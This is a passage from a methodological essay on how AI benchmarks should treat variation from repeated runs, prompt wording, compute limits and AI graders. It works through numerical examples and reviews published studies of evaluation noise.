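This assumption is more a definition of capability than a finding about the model. It defines capability as average performance over natural phrasings. Someone who wants to know the most that a model can do would instead define it as performance with the best phrasing, and every other phrasing would then have a negative effect. Both definitions could be applied to the same evidence about phrasings.

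The choice of theory can also change which ability a wrong answer counts against. Jo and Wilson tested seven open-source language models on eight tasks, including film recommendation. They first analysed the results with a theory on which this task required social reasoning but not separate world knowledge, so poor recommendations lowered the estimates of social reasoning. They then used a theory that included world knowledge, so that ignorance of films counted as interference with social reasoning rather than a lack of it. The estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher in this second analysis.

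Jo and Wilson consider the objection that many benchmarks are only quick engineering tools for checking whether a change has helped. They reply that even this use assumes that some variation matters and some does not. That is true, but the assumption can be modest. A developer whose product always uses one prompt can hold the prompt fixed without any view about what reasoning is or which skills it involves. Every evaluator needs to state clearly what claim the score should support. If the claim is about underlying abilities, the evaluator also needs a theory of those abilities.

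### Average over it, remove it or count it?

Once the claim is clear, an evaluator can decide how to treat any source of variation. If the claim is partly about how the model responds to that source, the variation is part of the capability and the evaluator should measure it. If the claim covers many conditions and none of them is the correct one, the evaluator should average over a sample of them. If the source moves scores away from what the claim is about, it is bias, and the evaluator should remove it or narrow the claim.

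Suppose a model takes a benchmark in five wordings, with enough runs of each to make random error negligible, and scores 54, 52, 50, 48 and 46.

| Claim | Treatment of wording | Score to use |
|---|---|---|
| How well the model does for typical users | Average over wordings like theirs | 50 |
| How well the model can do with a good prompt | Remove the loss from weaker wordings | 54 |
| How well the model does however users phrase a reasonable request | Count sensitivity to wording as part of the capability | 46 |

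The middle row needs care when scores are noisy. If the evaluator ran each of the five wordings once, with a standard error of 4 points, the highest score would be about 4.7 points too high on average even if all the wordings worked equally well. The evaluator should therefore pick the best wording, run it again and use the new score.

Psychologists have long made similar choices. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* lists sources of variation in cognitive test scores and ways to treat them. Testers can vary the item types so that skill with one type matters less, and offer practice tests to reduce differences in test-taking skill. But a person's tendency to make an effort may help to predict important outcomes outside the test, so removing its influence could make the scores less useful, even if it made them a purer measure of ability.

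Refusals raise the same issue in AI evaluations. Suppose a model declines a fifth of the questions on a hacking benchmark. If the developer wants to know what criminals could do with the model once they got around its refusals, the refusals are bias, because they hide what the model can do. If the developer wants to know how much the public version helps people who simply ask, the refusals are part of what the benchmark should measure. Averaging over more runs would not settle which score the developer needs.

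Even inconsistency between runs can be part of what an evaluator wants to measure. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment to NIST based on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 leading models, argues that evaluators should treat an AI system's reliability as an objective in its own right, because accuracy alone is not enough. "Reliability" here describes the system's behaviour, not the test, so a precise test can show that a model behaves erratically.

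Evaluators should make these decisions before they see the scores and apply them to every model. Otherwise, a developer could report 54 for its own model by treating weak wordings as bias, and 50 for an identical model from a competitor by averaging over the same wordings.

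## How should variation between repeated runs be treated?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software normally draws the next one at random according to those probabilities. The draw uses a pseudo-random number generator, so an evaluator who fixes the generator's starting value, called the seed, can in principle reproduce an answer exactly. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that this works only if everything else about the computation stays the same.

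### Why a fixed seed or zero temperature is not enough

Repeated runs can differ even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. Many evaluators use this setting and expect identical answers. The AI company Thinking Machines sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

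The cause is that computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. A server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are nearly tied, the amount of traffic on the server can therefore affect which one is chosen. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant code so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a separate speed test, the new code took 42 seconds instead of 26. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), evaluation software still commonly relies on the assumption that temperature 0 gives repeatable answers.

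Hardware has a similar effect. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Across these combinations, the standard deviation of one model's accuracy was 9 points on AIME'24, which has only 30 competition problems, and about 1 point on MATH500, which has 500 problems. The differences almost vanished with 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic.

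Agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps, vary for further reasons. A web page can change between runs, or a database can fail to respond in time, and fixing the random seed can't prevent this. Small differences also grow, because each action affects what the model reads next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe two runs of one model on the same programming task at temperature 0. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then it wrote "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and fixed the problem.

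A company that hosts a model may also update it without notice, and an evaluator can easily mistake the change for ordinary variation between runs. Rerunning some of the earliest items at the end of a study may reveal the update.

Suppressing the variation is a poor substitute for averaging over it. A fixed seed repeats one draw, so any luck in that draw becomes a constant error. Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the quantity being estimated. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 31.4% of its tasks at a temperature of 1 but only 20.4% at 0.

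### Retesting models and people

People remember questions and get tired, so psychologists measuring random error in test scores have to wait between tests or write a second version with different questions. The scores may then also differ because the person has changed or because the questions differ. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that a language model can give independent answers to the same question, so evaluators can measure the variation on each item directly.

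This advantage depends on a proper reset between runs. An agent that finds files left over from its last attempt is like a student who has kept notes from the previous exam. The same server fault may also affect runs launched together, in which case their errors are not independent and averaging will not cancel them.

### Noise from runs and noise from items

Wang separates two kinds of noise. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question. Data noise arises because a benchmark contains one set of questions rather than another, equally good set. Their variances add up to the total variance.

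Repeated runs reveal only prediction noise. In one of Wang's examples, two models whose answers involve no randomness score 50 and 52 on 100 true-or-false questions. Every rerun would reproduce the two-point lead. But a new set of 100 questions would typically move each score by about 5 points, so the lead is weak evidence that the higher-scoring model is better at such questions.

For a benchmark with n items and k runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

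variance = between-item variance / n + within-item variance / (n × k)

Between-item variance measures how much the model's chance of success differs from item to item. Within-item variance measures how much its results on one item differ from run to run, averaged over the items. Suppose a model solves 60% of 200 items on average, with a between-item variance of 0.16 and a within-item variance of 0.08. The standard error, in percentage points, is then:

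| Runs of each item | If the items are a sample of a wider set | If only these 200 items matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Endless | 2.8 | 0 |

The middle column applies to generalized accuracy, the model's success rate on all items of this kind. The right-hand column applies to benchmark accuracy, so it leaves out the between-item term. A company that wants its model to handle 200 specific customer requests needs the right-hand column. Anyone who uses the benchmark as evidence of mathematical or programming ability needs the middle one.

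For the wider claim, adding new items reduces the standard error much more than adding runs. Running 200 items ten times each gives a standard error of 2.9 points, while running 2,000 items once each takes the same 2,000 attempts and would give 1.1 points. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, therefore advise evaluators to use every available item before adding runs.

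The same paper gives a simpler formula that divides by the total number of attempts, as if they were all independent. For ten runs of 200 items it gives 1.1 points, which is correct only if each of the 2,000 attempts used a different item. With repeated items, this figure is too small for the wider claim and too large for the narrow one.

Current benchmarks often have fewer than 200 items. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists 66 tasks for Terminal-Bench 4.1, with three attempts at each. If the variances were the same as in the example, the standard error would be 2.0 points for performance on these 66 tasks and 5.3 points for performance on tasks of this kind in general.

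The two variances can differ greatly between benchmarks with the same average score. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, compares two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were more consistent on each question, but their success varied more from one question to another. On problems about the validity of arguments, they were less consistent on each question, but their success varied less between questions. Extra runs would therefore improve the precision of the average score more for the second set.

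Adding items from the same source also has limits. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) resampled the results of 37 models on HELM, which combines 16 groups of tests. Using only a tenth of the questions in each group hardly changed the ranking, but choosing different groups could easily have changed it.

Evaluators should estimate within-item variance from the results for each item, not just the total score of each run. Wang simulated five runs of 100 items and estimated the noise both ways. The estimates based on totals had about 500 times the variance of those based on item results, because each used only five numbers, whereas the item results gave 100 separate estimates to average.

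### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models take the same items, hard items lower both scores, so much of the luck in the choice of items cancels out when an evaluator subtracts one score from the other. A paired comparison uses this by analysing the difference on each item.

Suppose two models both have the variances in the example, and their chances of success on the 200 items correlate at 0.9. In a paired analysis, the between-item variance of the difference is 2 × 0.16 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.032, compared with 0.32 in an unpaired analysis. The within-item variance of the difference is 0.16 in both analyses, because the two models' random draws are independent.

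| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed at the 95% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, 1 run | 4.9 points | 9.6 points |
| Unpaired, 10 runs | 4.1 points | 8.0 points |
| Paired, 1 run | 3.1 points | 6.1 points |
| Paired, 10 runs | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |

Pairing removes most of the data noise and leaves mostly prediction noise, which extra runs can reduce. This is why ten runs halve the standard error in the paired analysis but hardly reduce it in the unpaired one.

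Wang found the same pattern in real benchmarks, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired analysis of single runs. Either pairing or averaging over runs reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. In paired comparisons on MATH500, data noise was typically less than half as large as prediction noise. It was about a sixth as large for two versions of a model in training, tested on a set of software repairs. The balance depends on settings such as temperature. On one code-reasoning benchmark, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2.

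Wang offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published scores. The standard error of a paired difference between single runs is usually close to that of one model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of items solved. In the example this gives 3.5 points, near the 3.1 in the table.

### How much do agents vary?

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must resolve a reported problem in real software. They used two scaffolds and two temperatures and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. They calculate that, at the median standard deviation, an evaluator needs nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting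 a true difference of 2 points, and 36 runs for a difference of 1 point.

These figures treat the 500 tasks as fixed, so they do not allow for data noise. They also come from agents that solved between 16% and 64% of the tasks. The maximum standard deviation is smaller for an agent that solves 95%, at about 1 point. Bjarnason and colleagues report that variation never fell at temperature 0 and sometimes rose, but ten totals give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The increase they highlight, from 0.7 to 1.2 points, is not statistically significant.

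An agent's average score can be stable across runs even when its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one coding agent's evaluation five times, and its overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet of 32 test scenarios, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 only sometimes. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one agent's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.68, although the software returned to the same starting state before each run.

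Some of this variation may come from the items. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines ambiguous instructions as a possible source. If an agent reads an instruction in two reasonable ways on two runs, and the grader accepts only one, the agent will look erratic because of a flaw in the item, which needs rewriting.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents up to 64 times on each question and calculated an intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in single results that comes from differences between items. In the 200-item example, this correlation is 0.16/0.24, or 0.67. On the hardest questions of GAIA, a test for general assistants, the correlation was 0.30 for GPT-4o, which solved 6.6%, and 0.63 for GPT-5, which solved 44.2%. They conclude that evaluators should trust a gain in accuracy only if the correlation also rises.

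That advice is mistaken. The coefficient describes how well a single attempt separates easy questions from hard ones, not how well the benchmark separates models. Suppose one model always solves the same half of the items, and its successor solves every item 90% of the time. The correlation between runs falls from 1 to 0, even though accuracy rises from 50% to 90%. The standard error of the difference is the right check on whether a gain is due to luck.

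### When the computer affects the score

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a test of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic tried six settings, from strict enforcement of these amounts to no limit. Failures caused by the computer system fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, and the model's score rose by 6 points.

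The score rose partly because there were fewer system failures and partly because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory. Up to three times the recommended resources, system failures fell to 2.1% but the score did not change significantly, mostly because the agent would have failed those tasks anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost 4 points while system failures fell by only 1.6 percentage points. On one statistical task, some models begin by installing large software packages and run out of memory under a tight limit before they have written any code, while others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit.

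If every run uses the same memory limit, the limit is a hidden facet. When a brief spike in memory use stops an agent that was about to succeed, the failure is measurement error, and the evaluator should prevent it. But working with little memory and making good use of plenty are different capabilities, so the evaluator has to choose a limit that fits the claim.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts at each. Anthropic also noticed, without measuring it, that scores changed with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers. It recommends spreading runs over several days and being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match.

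### When inconsistency is part of the result

So far the aim has been to estimate average success. Suppose model A always solves the same 60% of items, and model B has a 60% chance of solving each item on each run.

| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| Success at least once in five attempts | 60% | 99% |
| Success in all five attempts | 60% | 8% |

Each row is a different estimand, the exact quantity an evaluation aims to estimate. Evaluators usually write them as pass@1, pass@5 and pass^5. The differences are large for real agents too. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on average, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five.

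The probability of at least one success is the right estimand when somebody can easily recognise a correct result, as with a formal proof or a working cyberattack. Wang gives an example in which one model solves every problem 10% of the time, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second model has the higher average, 50% against 10%, but if a checker can verify answers, the first overtakes it at seven attempts per problem and eventually solves them all.

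Success in every attempt matters when nobody checks the work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful to a person who reviews its output, but unacceptable when it works alone. They ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, GAIA and a customer service simulation. Accuracy had risen substantially over two years of model releases, but overall reliability had improved only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

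Their measure of consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 whether the agent always succeeds or always fails, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. It is also too high when there are few runs. An agent with an even chance on every task should score 0, but with five runs per task it will score 0.2 on average, because five runs cannot split evenly and sometimes all come out the same.

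Estimating the chance of succeeding several times in a row also requires more runs than estimating an average success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds on 6 of 10 runs of a task. Of the 252 possible sets of five runs, 6 contain only successes, so the estimated chance of five successes in a row is 6/252, or 2.4%. An evaluator with only three runs could not calculate this estimate.

### What the accounts of validity imply

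If the claim concerns average success, variation between runs is noise. Averaging over more runs then raises validity on the observed-score version of the correlational account and leaves it unchanged on the causal account. On a use-based account, it raises validity if the noise could change the decision. On all three accounts, an evaluator who needs more precision should average over more runs.

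If the claim concerns dependable performance, averaging across runs removes the difference the evaluator wants to measure. With enough runs, models A and B both average 60%, so the average cannot correlate with the difference in their dependability, and that difference has no effect on the average. A company choosing an agent to work unsupervised would wrongly conclude that the two are equally suitable. The rate of success in all five attempts distinguishes them. Estimates of this rate also have random error, which more runs of each item will reduce without hiding the model's inconsistency.

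## How should variation between prompts be treated?

Averaging over runs does not remove the effect of the prompt, so evaluators also have to decide which prompts to use and how to combine the results.

### Which prompts are interchangeable?

A prompt variant is a different text that presents the same item. An evaluator can vary the template, meaning the instructions and layout that surround every item, for example by changing "Answer with a single letter" to "Reply with only the letter of your choice". An evaluator can also reword the items themselves, for example by changing "twelve eggs" to "a dozen eggs".

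Prompt variants are interchangeable only if they set the same task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* requires variants to have the same content, answer format, level of reasoning and method of scoring. It tested three models on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. Four prompts that met the condition gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompts accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were incomplete. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%.

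Some changes to a prompt, such as adding a worked example, a hint about the method or room to reason before answering, may help a model solve an item that it would otherwise fail. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave law school admission questions to eight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Rewording the instructions made little difference, but switching off the reasoning in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 lowered their accuracy by up to 8 points. An evaluator who averaged scores across both kinds of change would be combining results from two different tests.

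Typing errors are harder to classify. A misspelt question has the same answer as the original, but answering it also requires deciphering the misspelling. Misspelt questions belong among the variants if the claim is about how well a model serves people who type carelessly, but they introduce bias if the claim is about knowledge of chemistry.

### Early findings on format and wording

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports the effect of changing only a prompt's formatting, such as the punctuation, spacing and capital letters in labels like "Passage:" and "Answer:". With ten formats on each of 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. The largest gap for any model was 76 points. In two comparisons between models, a lead of at least 2 points in one format became a deficit of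 at least 2 points in another about 14% of the time.

The gap between the best and worst formats grows with the number of formats tested. If format effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected gap is 3.4 points for three formats, 6.2 for ten and 10.0 for a hundred. The standard deviation does not grow in this way, so it allows fairer comparisons between studies.

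*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect of wording by testing 20 models on 39 tasks, most of which had roughly 200 paraphrased instructions. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in a request for a word without a certain letter lowered one model's accuracy by an average of 28 points and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46. On another task, a model ranked first with one instruction and ninth with another.

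The models in both studies are now several generations old. Both studies also used rigid scoring rules, and later work suggests that these rules produced much of the variation.

### How much of the variation came from scoring?

Suppose a model answers "B" to one prompt and "The answer is (B)" to another. A program that accepts only "B" will record lower accuracy on the second prompt, although the model chose the same option. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, compared rigid scoring with an AI grader that judged whether an answer meant the same as the correct one. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method compared the probabilities the model gave to the options and ignored what the model wrote.

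On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points with the AI grader. For the same four models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On competition mathematics, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave equally stable results without an AI grader.

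Better scoring did not stabilise every ranking. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the correlation for those four models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. But with so few models, small changes in ranking affect the correlation a lot. If two pairs of neighbours swap places, it falls from 1 to 0.60.

*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) identifies underspecified prompts as another cause of sensitivity. Many studies of sensitivity had used minimal prompts that neither described the task nor listed the permitted answers. On MMLU, ten such prompts gave a small Llama model an average accuracy of 43.6%, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points. Ten prompts with proper instructions gave 57.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Under the same scoring method, however, instructions lowered accuracy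 on a news classification task. Still, a model has to infer the task from a minimal prompt, so it is doubtful whether ten such prompts set the same task.

### Newer models

Ku tested eight models on 1,037 questions with three prompts: the bare question, detailed instructions to reason like an expert tutor, and an instruction to reply with one letter. No model's overall score differed significantly between prompts. GPT-5, for example, scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. A different prompt could have raised scores this high only slightly, although a bad one could still have lowered them. The two smallest models scored around 60%, so their scores could have moved substantially either way, but they varied by at most 1.5 points.

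In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made more disruptive changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many points three of their models lost on average under the worst change of each kind.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, extra spaces and similar damage to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Stray characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
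| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

These losses are larger than typical ones because they come from the worst change in each group. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so its normal losses may be smaller. Damaged text still reduced the performance of the strongest models.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, reworded each problem about 20 times and tested eight open models with a lenient AI grader. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the problems as originally worded. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in all of them.

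Phi-4 could get the low figure of 38% without scoring that low on any particular wording. Suppose a model has a 95.5% chance of solving any problem in any wording, independently of the others. Its expected score is 95.5% on every wording, but it will solve all 21 wordings for only 38% of the problems. Thakur and colleagues set the temperature to 0, but a rewording can still tip a close choice between tokens, much as a new random draw would. To separate the effect of wording from ordinary inconsistency, they would have had to compare the changes between wordings with the changes between repeated runs of the same wording at a normal temperature.

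The rewordings also may not all set the same task. An AI model checked them, and the study did not compare the model's judgements with human ones. In one example, a problem about the thickness of four books became a string of questions, and Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. The paper prints a shortened version of that rewording, without the measurements, so a reader cannot tell whether Phi-4 was right.

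### Answers can change while the average stays still

Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variance on MMLU to prompts, whereas *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* attributes 2.7% to them. The figures differ partly because Romanou and colleagues included typos and ran each prompt only once, so their figure includes variation between runs, and they describe it as an upper bound. They also measured changes in individual answers, while the other study measured uncertainty in the average score.

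Suppose a new wording changes the verdict on 100 of 1,000 items, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt. The changes largely cancel, so the score typically moves by only about 1 point. If the benchmark has 100 items and 10 verdicts change, the score typically moves by about 3 points. Human annotators in the study by Hua and colleagues found this kind of variation too. Average scores were stable, but the verdict varied across the 12 templates on 27% of questions.

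The classroom study *Knowledge without Wisdom* found a similar pattern when 16 models rated aspects of teaching from lesson transcripts. Prompts alone explained 2% of the variance in the study's measure of error, with an interval of 0 to 58%. The combination of model, prompt and transcript explained 14%. No prompt was clearly better overall, but the choice of prompt affected which lessons a given model misjudged.

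Adding items reduces effects that differ from item to item, but not an effect that a prompt has on all of a model's answers. This is why the coefficient for the earlier one-prompt design could not exceed 0.80, however many items were added.

### Three estimands

Whether the remaining variation is noise depends on which of three quantities the evaluator wants to estimate.

| Estimand | A claim that needs it | Prompts to use |
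|---|---|---|
| Performance under one named prompt | "The model will work in our product, which always uses this prompt" | The product's own prompt |
| Average performance over a defined set of prompts | "The model works well for people who phrase requests in their own way" | A sample of those people's phrasings |
| Best performance under good prompting | "The model cannot do this task" | The best prompt that a serious search can find |

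If a report claims to measure a model's performance with one named prompt, variation between prompts is irrelevant, but the result applies only to that prompt. A leaderboard that uses one template for every model estimates performance with that template, although readers often take it as a general ranking.

When the goal is to estimate a model's average score across a defined set of prompts, variation between prompts is random error if the evaluator samples the prompts from that set. Evaluators do not have to run every prompt on every item. To reduce the cost of estimating averages for OpenAI's models, Mizrahi and colleagues drew one paraphrase at random for each item, then repeated the process 20 times. A single round costs no more than an ordinary evaluation.

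A model's average and best scores across instructions can give opposite impressions. On a rhyming task, two models tied for first place at 74% with their best instructions but averaged only 17% and 15% over all instructions. Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score, which multiplies the best score by one minus the gap between best and average. For the model that averaged 17%, this is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or 0.32. A model that scored 32% with every instruction would get the same combined score, even though the first model scores more than twice as high with its best instruction. The combined score therefore cannot replace the average and best scores.

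### Showing that a model cannot do something

One success under a fair prompt is evidence that a model can do a task, if luck is unlikely to explain it. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model can't, because another prompt might have worked. A poor prompt is therefore a systematic error when the claim is that a model can't do a task, as it was for the developer whose weak prompt hid the fact that a model was dangerous.

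*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) compared the standard prompts of the HELM benchmark with several that were built more carefully. The best-performing prompt raised average accuracy across six models by 6% and changed the rankings on five of seven benchmarks. o3 Mini, a reasoning model, gained less than the others.

The evaluator should search for prompts separately for each model, since Sclar and colleagues found that a format that suits one model may not suit another. Giving every model the same prompt is fair for the first estimand but can be unfair for the third, where fairness means putting the same effort into the search for each model.

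No search can prove that a better prompt does not exist, so a claim that a model cannot do a task is only as strong as the search for a prompt that makes it succeed. The search also needs a limit, because almost any model could succeed if the prompt contained the solution. A reasonable limit is to allow any prompt that the model's relevant users could write without already having the answer. For a claim about what criminals could do with a model, such prompts might include an expert's advice on method.

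The "best" score that Thakur and colleagues report counts an item as solved if the model answers it correctly under any wording. No single prompt achieves that score, and a user could obtain it only by knowing which answer was right. On four-option questions, a model that made a new random guess for each of 21 wordings would score 99.8%, so a high score is little evidence of what a model knows. On MMLU, all eight of their models scored between 89% and 97% by this measure, including one that solved only 46% of the questions in their original wording.

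### The best of ten equally good prompts

A search for the best prompt also favors prompts that scored well by luck, as the example of the five wordings showed. Suppose ten prompts are equally good and each result has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 3 points. The highest of the ten errors will average 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the winning prompt will look about 4.6 points better than it is, on average. This exaggeration grows with the number of prompts tried.

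| Equally good prompts compared | Average exaggeration of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points |

If all the prompts are tested on the same items, an easy set of items raises every score together, so only errors that differ between prompts affect which one wins. If the errors correlate at 0.5 between prompts, the exaggeration from choosing the highest-scoring of ten prompts falls from 4.6 to 3.3 points. The easy items still inflate the winner's score as an estimate of performance on other items.

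A large difference between prompts on a small test can be illusory. On a 77-question law school test, one of Ku's small models scored 53% with the question alone and 70% with an added instruction to reply with one letter. On the larger set of 1,037 questions, it scored 63.2% and 62.7%, respectively. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) also found that prompt rankings were especially unstable on small sets of items.

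Choosing the prompt on one set of items and scoring it on another avoids exaggerating the score. Rerunning the best prompt on the same items removes only the luck between runs, and the prompt may still happen to suit those items. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend new items for this reason. However, their own prompt search for OpenAI's models ended by comparing ten prompts on the same items used for the final score, so that score is probably still somewhat exaggerated.

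Scoring the winning prompt on new items removes the exaggeration, but the evaluator may still have chosen the wrong prompt. Suppose the ten prompts truly differ, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each result again has a standard error of 3 points. On average, the apparent winner will look 6.5 points better than the average prompt but will really be only 3.3 points better, while the best prompt will be 4.6 points better. The score on new items is therefore an unbiased estimate for the chosen prompt but understates the model's best performance by about 1.4 points. If the evaluator uses four times as many items to choose the prompt, the winner's real advantage rises to 4.1 points. When the claim is that a model cannot do something, it is worth spending much of the budget on searching for the best prompt.

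### Validity under each prompt

On the causal account, the evaluator should ask whether capability still affects the scores under each prompt. With one template and rigid scoring, Gemma-2 got only 25% on ARC-Challenge, about what guessing would achieve with four options, yet it averaged 90% with the AI grader. Its knowledge of science apparently had little or no effect on the 25% score.

To find where the connection fails, Pecher and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answer from a model's internal activity. Incomplete prompts only marginally affected the classifiers' accuracy, and the problems emerged mainly in the final layers, just before the output. This suggests that the models had computed more than their scores showed, although a classifier can also detect information that the model does not use. A more direct test would be to train a model further on the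 subject and see whether its score rises under every prompt.

On the correlational account, variation between prompts matters to the extent that it changes the ranking of models. Romanou and colleagues found that a single change to the prompts altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes cases where only two adjacent models swapped places, which leaves a rank correlation of 0.94, so the correlations are more informative. Without worked examples in the prompt, they averaged from 0.63 to 0.67 for added quotation marks and newlines, and from 0.87 to 0.91 for split words and extra spaces around punctuation.

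If we treat the correlation between prompts as a reliability coefficient, its square root estimates how strongly one prompt's scores correlate with the average over all such prompts. For the four models on ARC-Challenge, this gives about 0.55 with rigid scoring and 0.96 with the AI grader. These values are rough because they come from rank correlations among only four models. Even the higher value is only a correlation with average scores, so it does not show that the prompts bring out the best a model can do.

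## How should variation between graders be treated?

Much of the sensitivity to prompts in older studies disappeared when evaluators replaced rigid scoring programs with an AI grader. AI models now also grade essays, legal advice and refusals of harmful requests, which a program cannot check against an answer key. Researchers call these AI graders "judges". They are cheaper than human graders, but two judges can score the same answers very differently.

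### Four kinds of grader error

Suppose an ideal grader would give model A 70 points and model B 66. The table shows how a real grader could go wrong.

| Error | Example | Reported scores for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | The grader marks the same answers differently each time | 70 and 66 on average |
| Severity | The grader takes 10 points off every model | 60 and 56 |
| Favouritism | The grader likes B's style and adds 6 points | 70 and 72 |
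| Version change | An update after A's answers were marked makes the grader 8 points more generous | 70 and 74 |

Inconsistency is random error, so its effect shrinks as the evaluator adds items or grades each answer again. Evaluators who measure it should check that the second grading is new. When Anand first repeated each grading for *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), 99.8% of the repeats were identical because the service was returning stored responses.

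A severe grader, like the lenient one in an earlier example, distorts scores but not the differences between them if it shifts every model's score by the same amount. With right-or-wrong marking, the amounts usually differ. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, an AI grader agreed with human annotators on 88.3% of one model's answers. Only the annotators accepted another 10.8%, and only the grader accepted the remaining 0.9%, so the model's score fell from 72.0% with the annotators to 62.1% with the grader. The grader rejected 15% of the answers that the annotators accepted. At the same error rates, a model that the annotators scored at 90% would get about 77% from the grader, and its lead over the first model would shrink from 18 points to 15.

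A grader's favouritism does not cancel when two models are compared, because it affects one model's scores more than the other's. A new version of the grader can differ in both severity and favouritism. If the evaluator regrades model A's answers with the new version, the change in severity no longer affects the comparison, but any favouritism in the new version still does.

A single grader's severity and favouritism are constant errors. Averaging scores from several graders reduces the errors that differ between them, but not the errors they share.

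### How much depends on the choice of grader?

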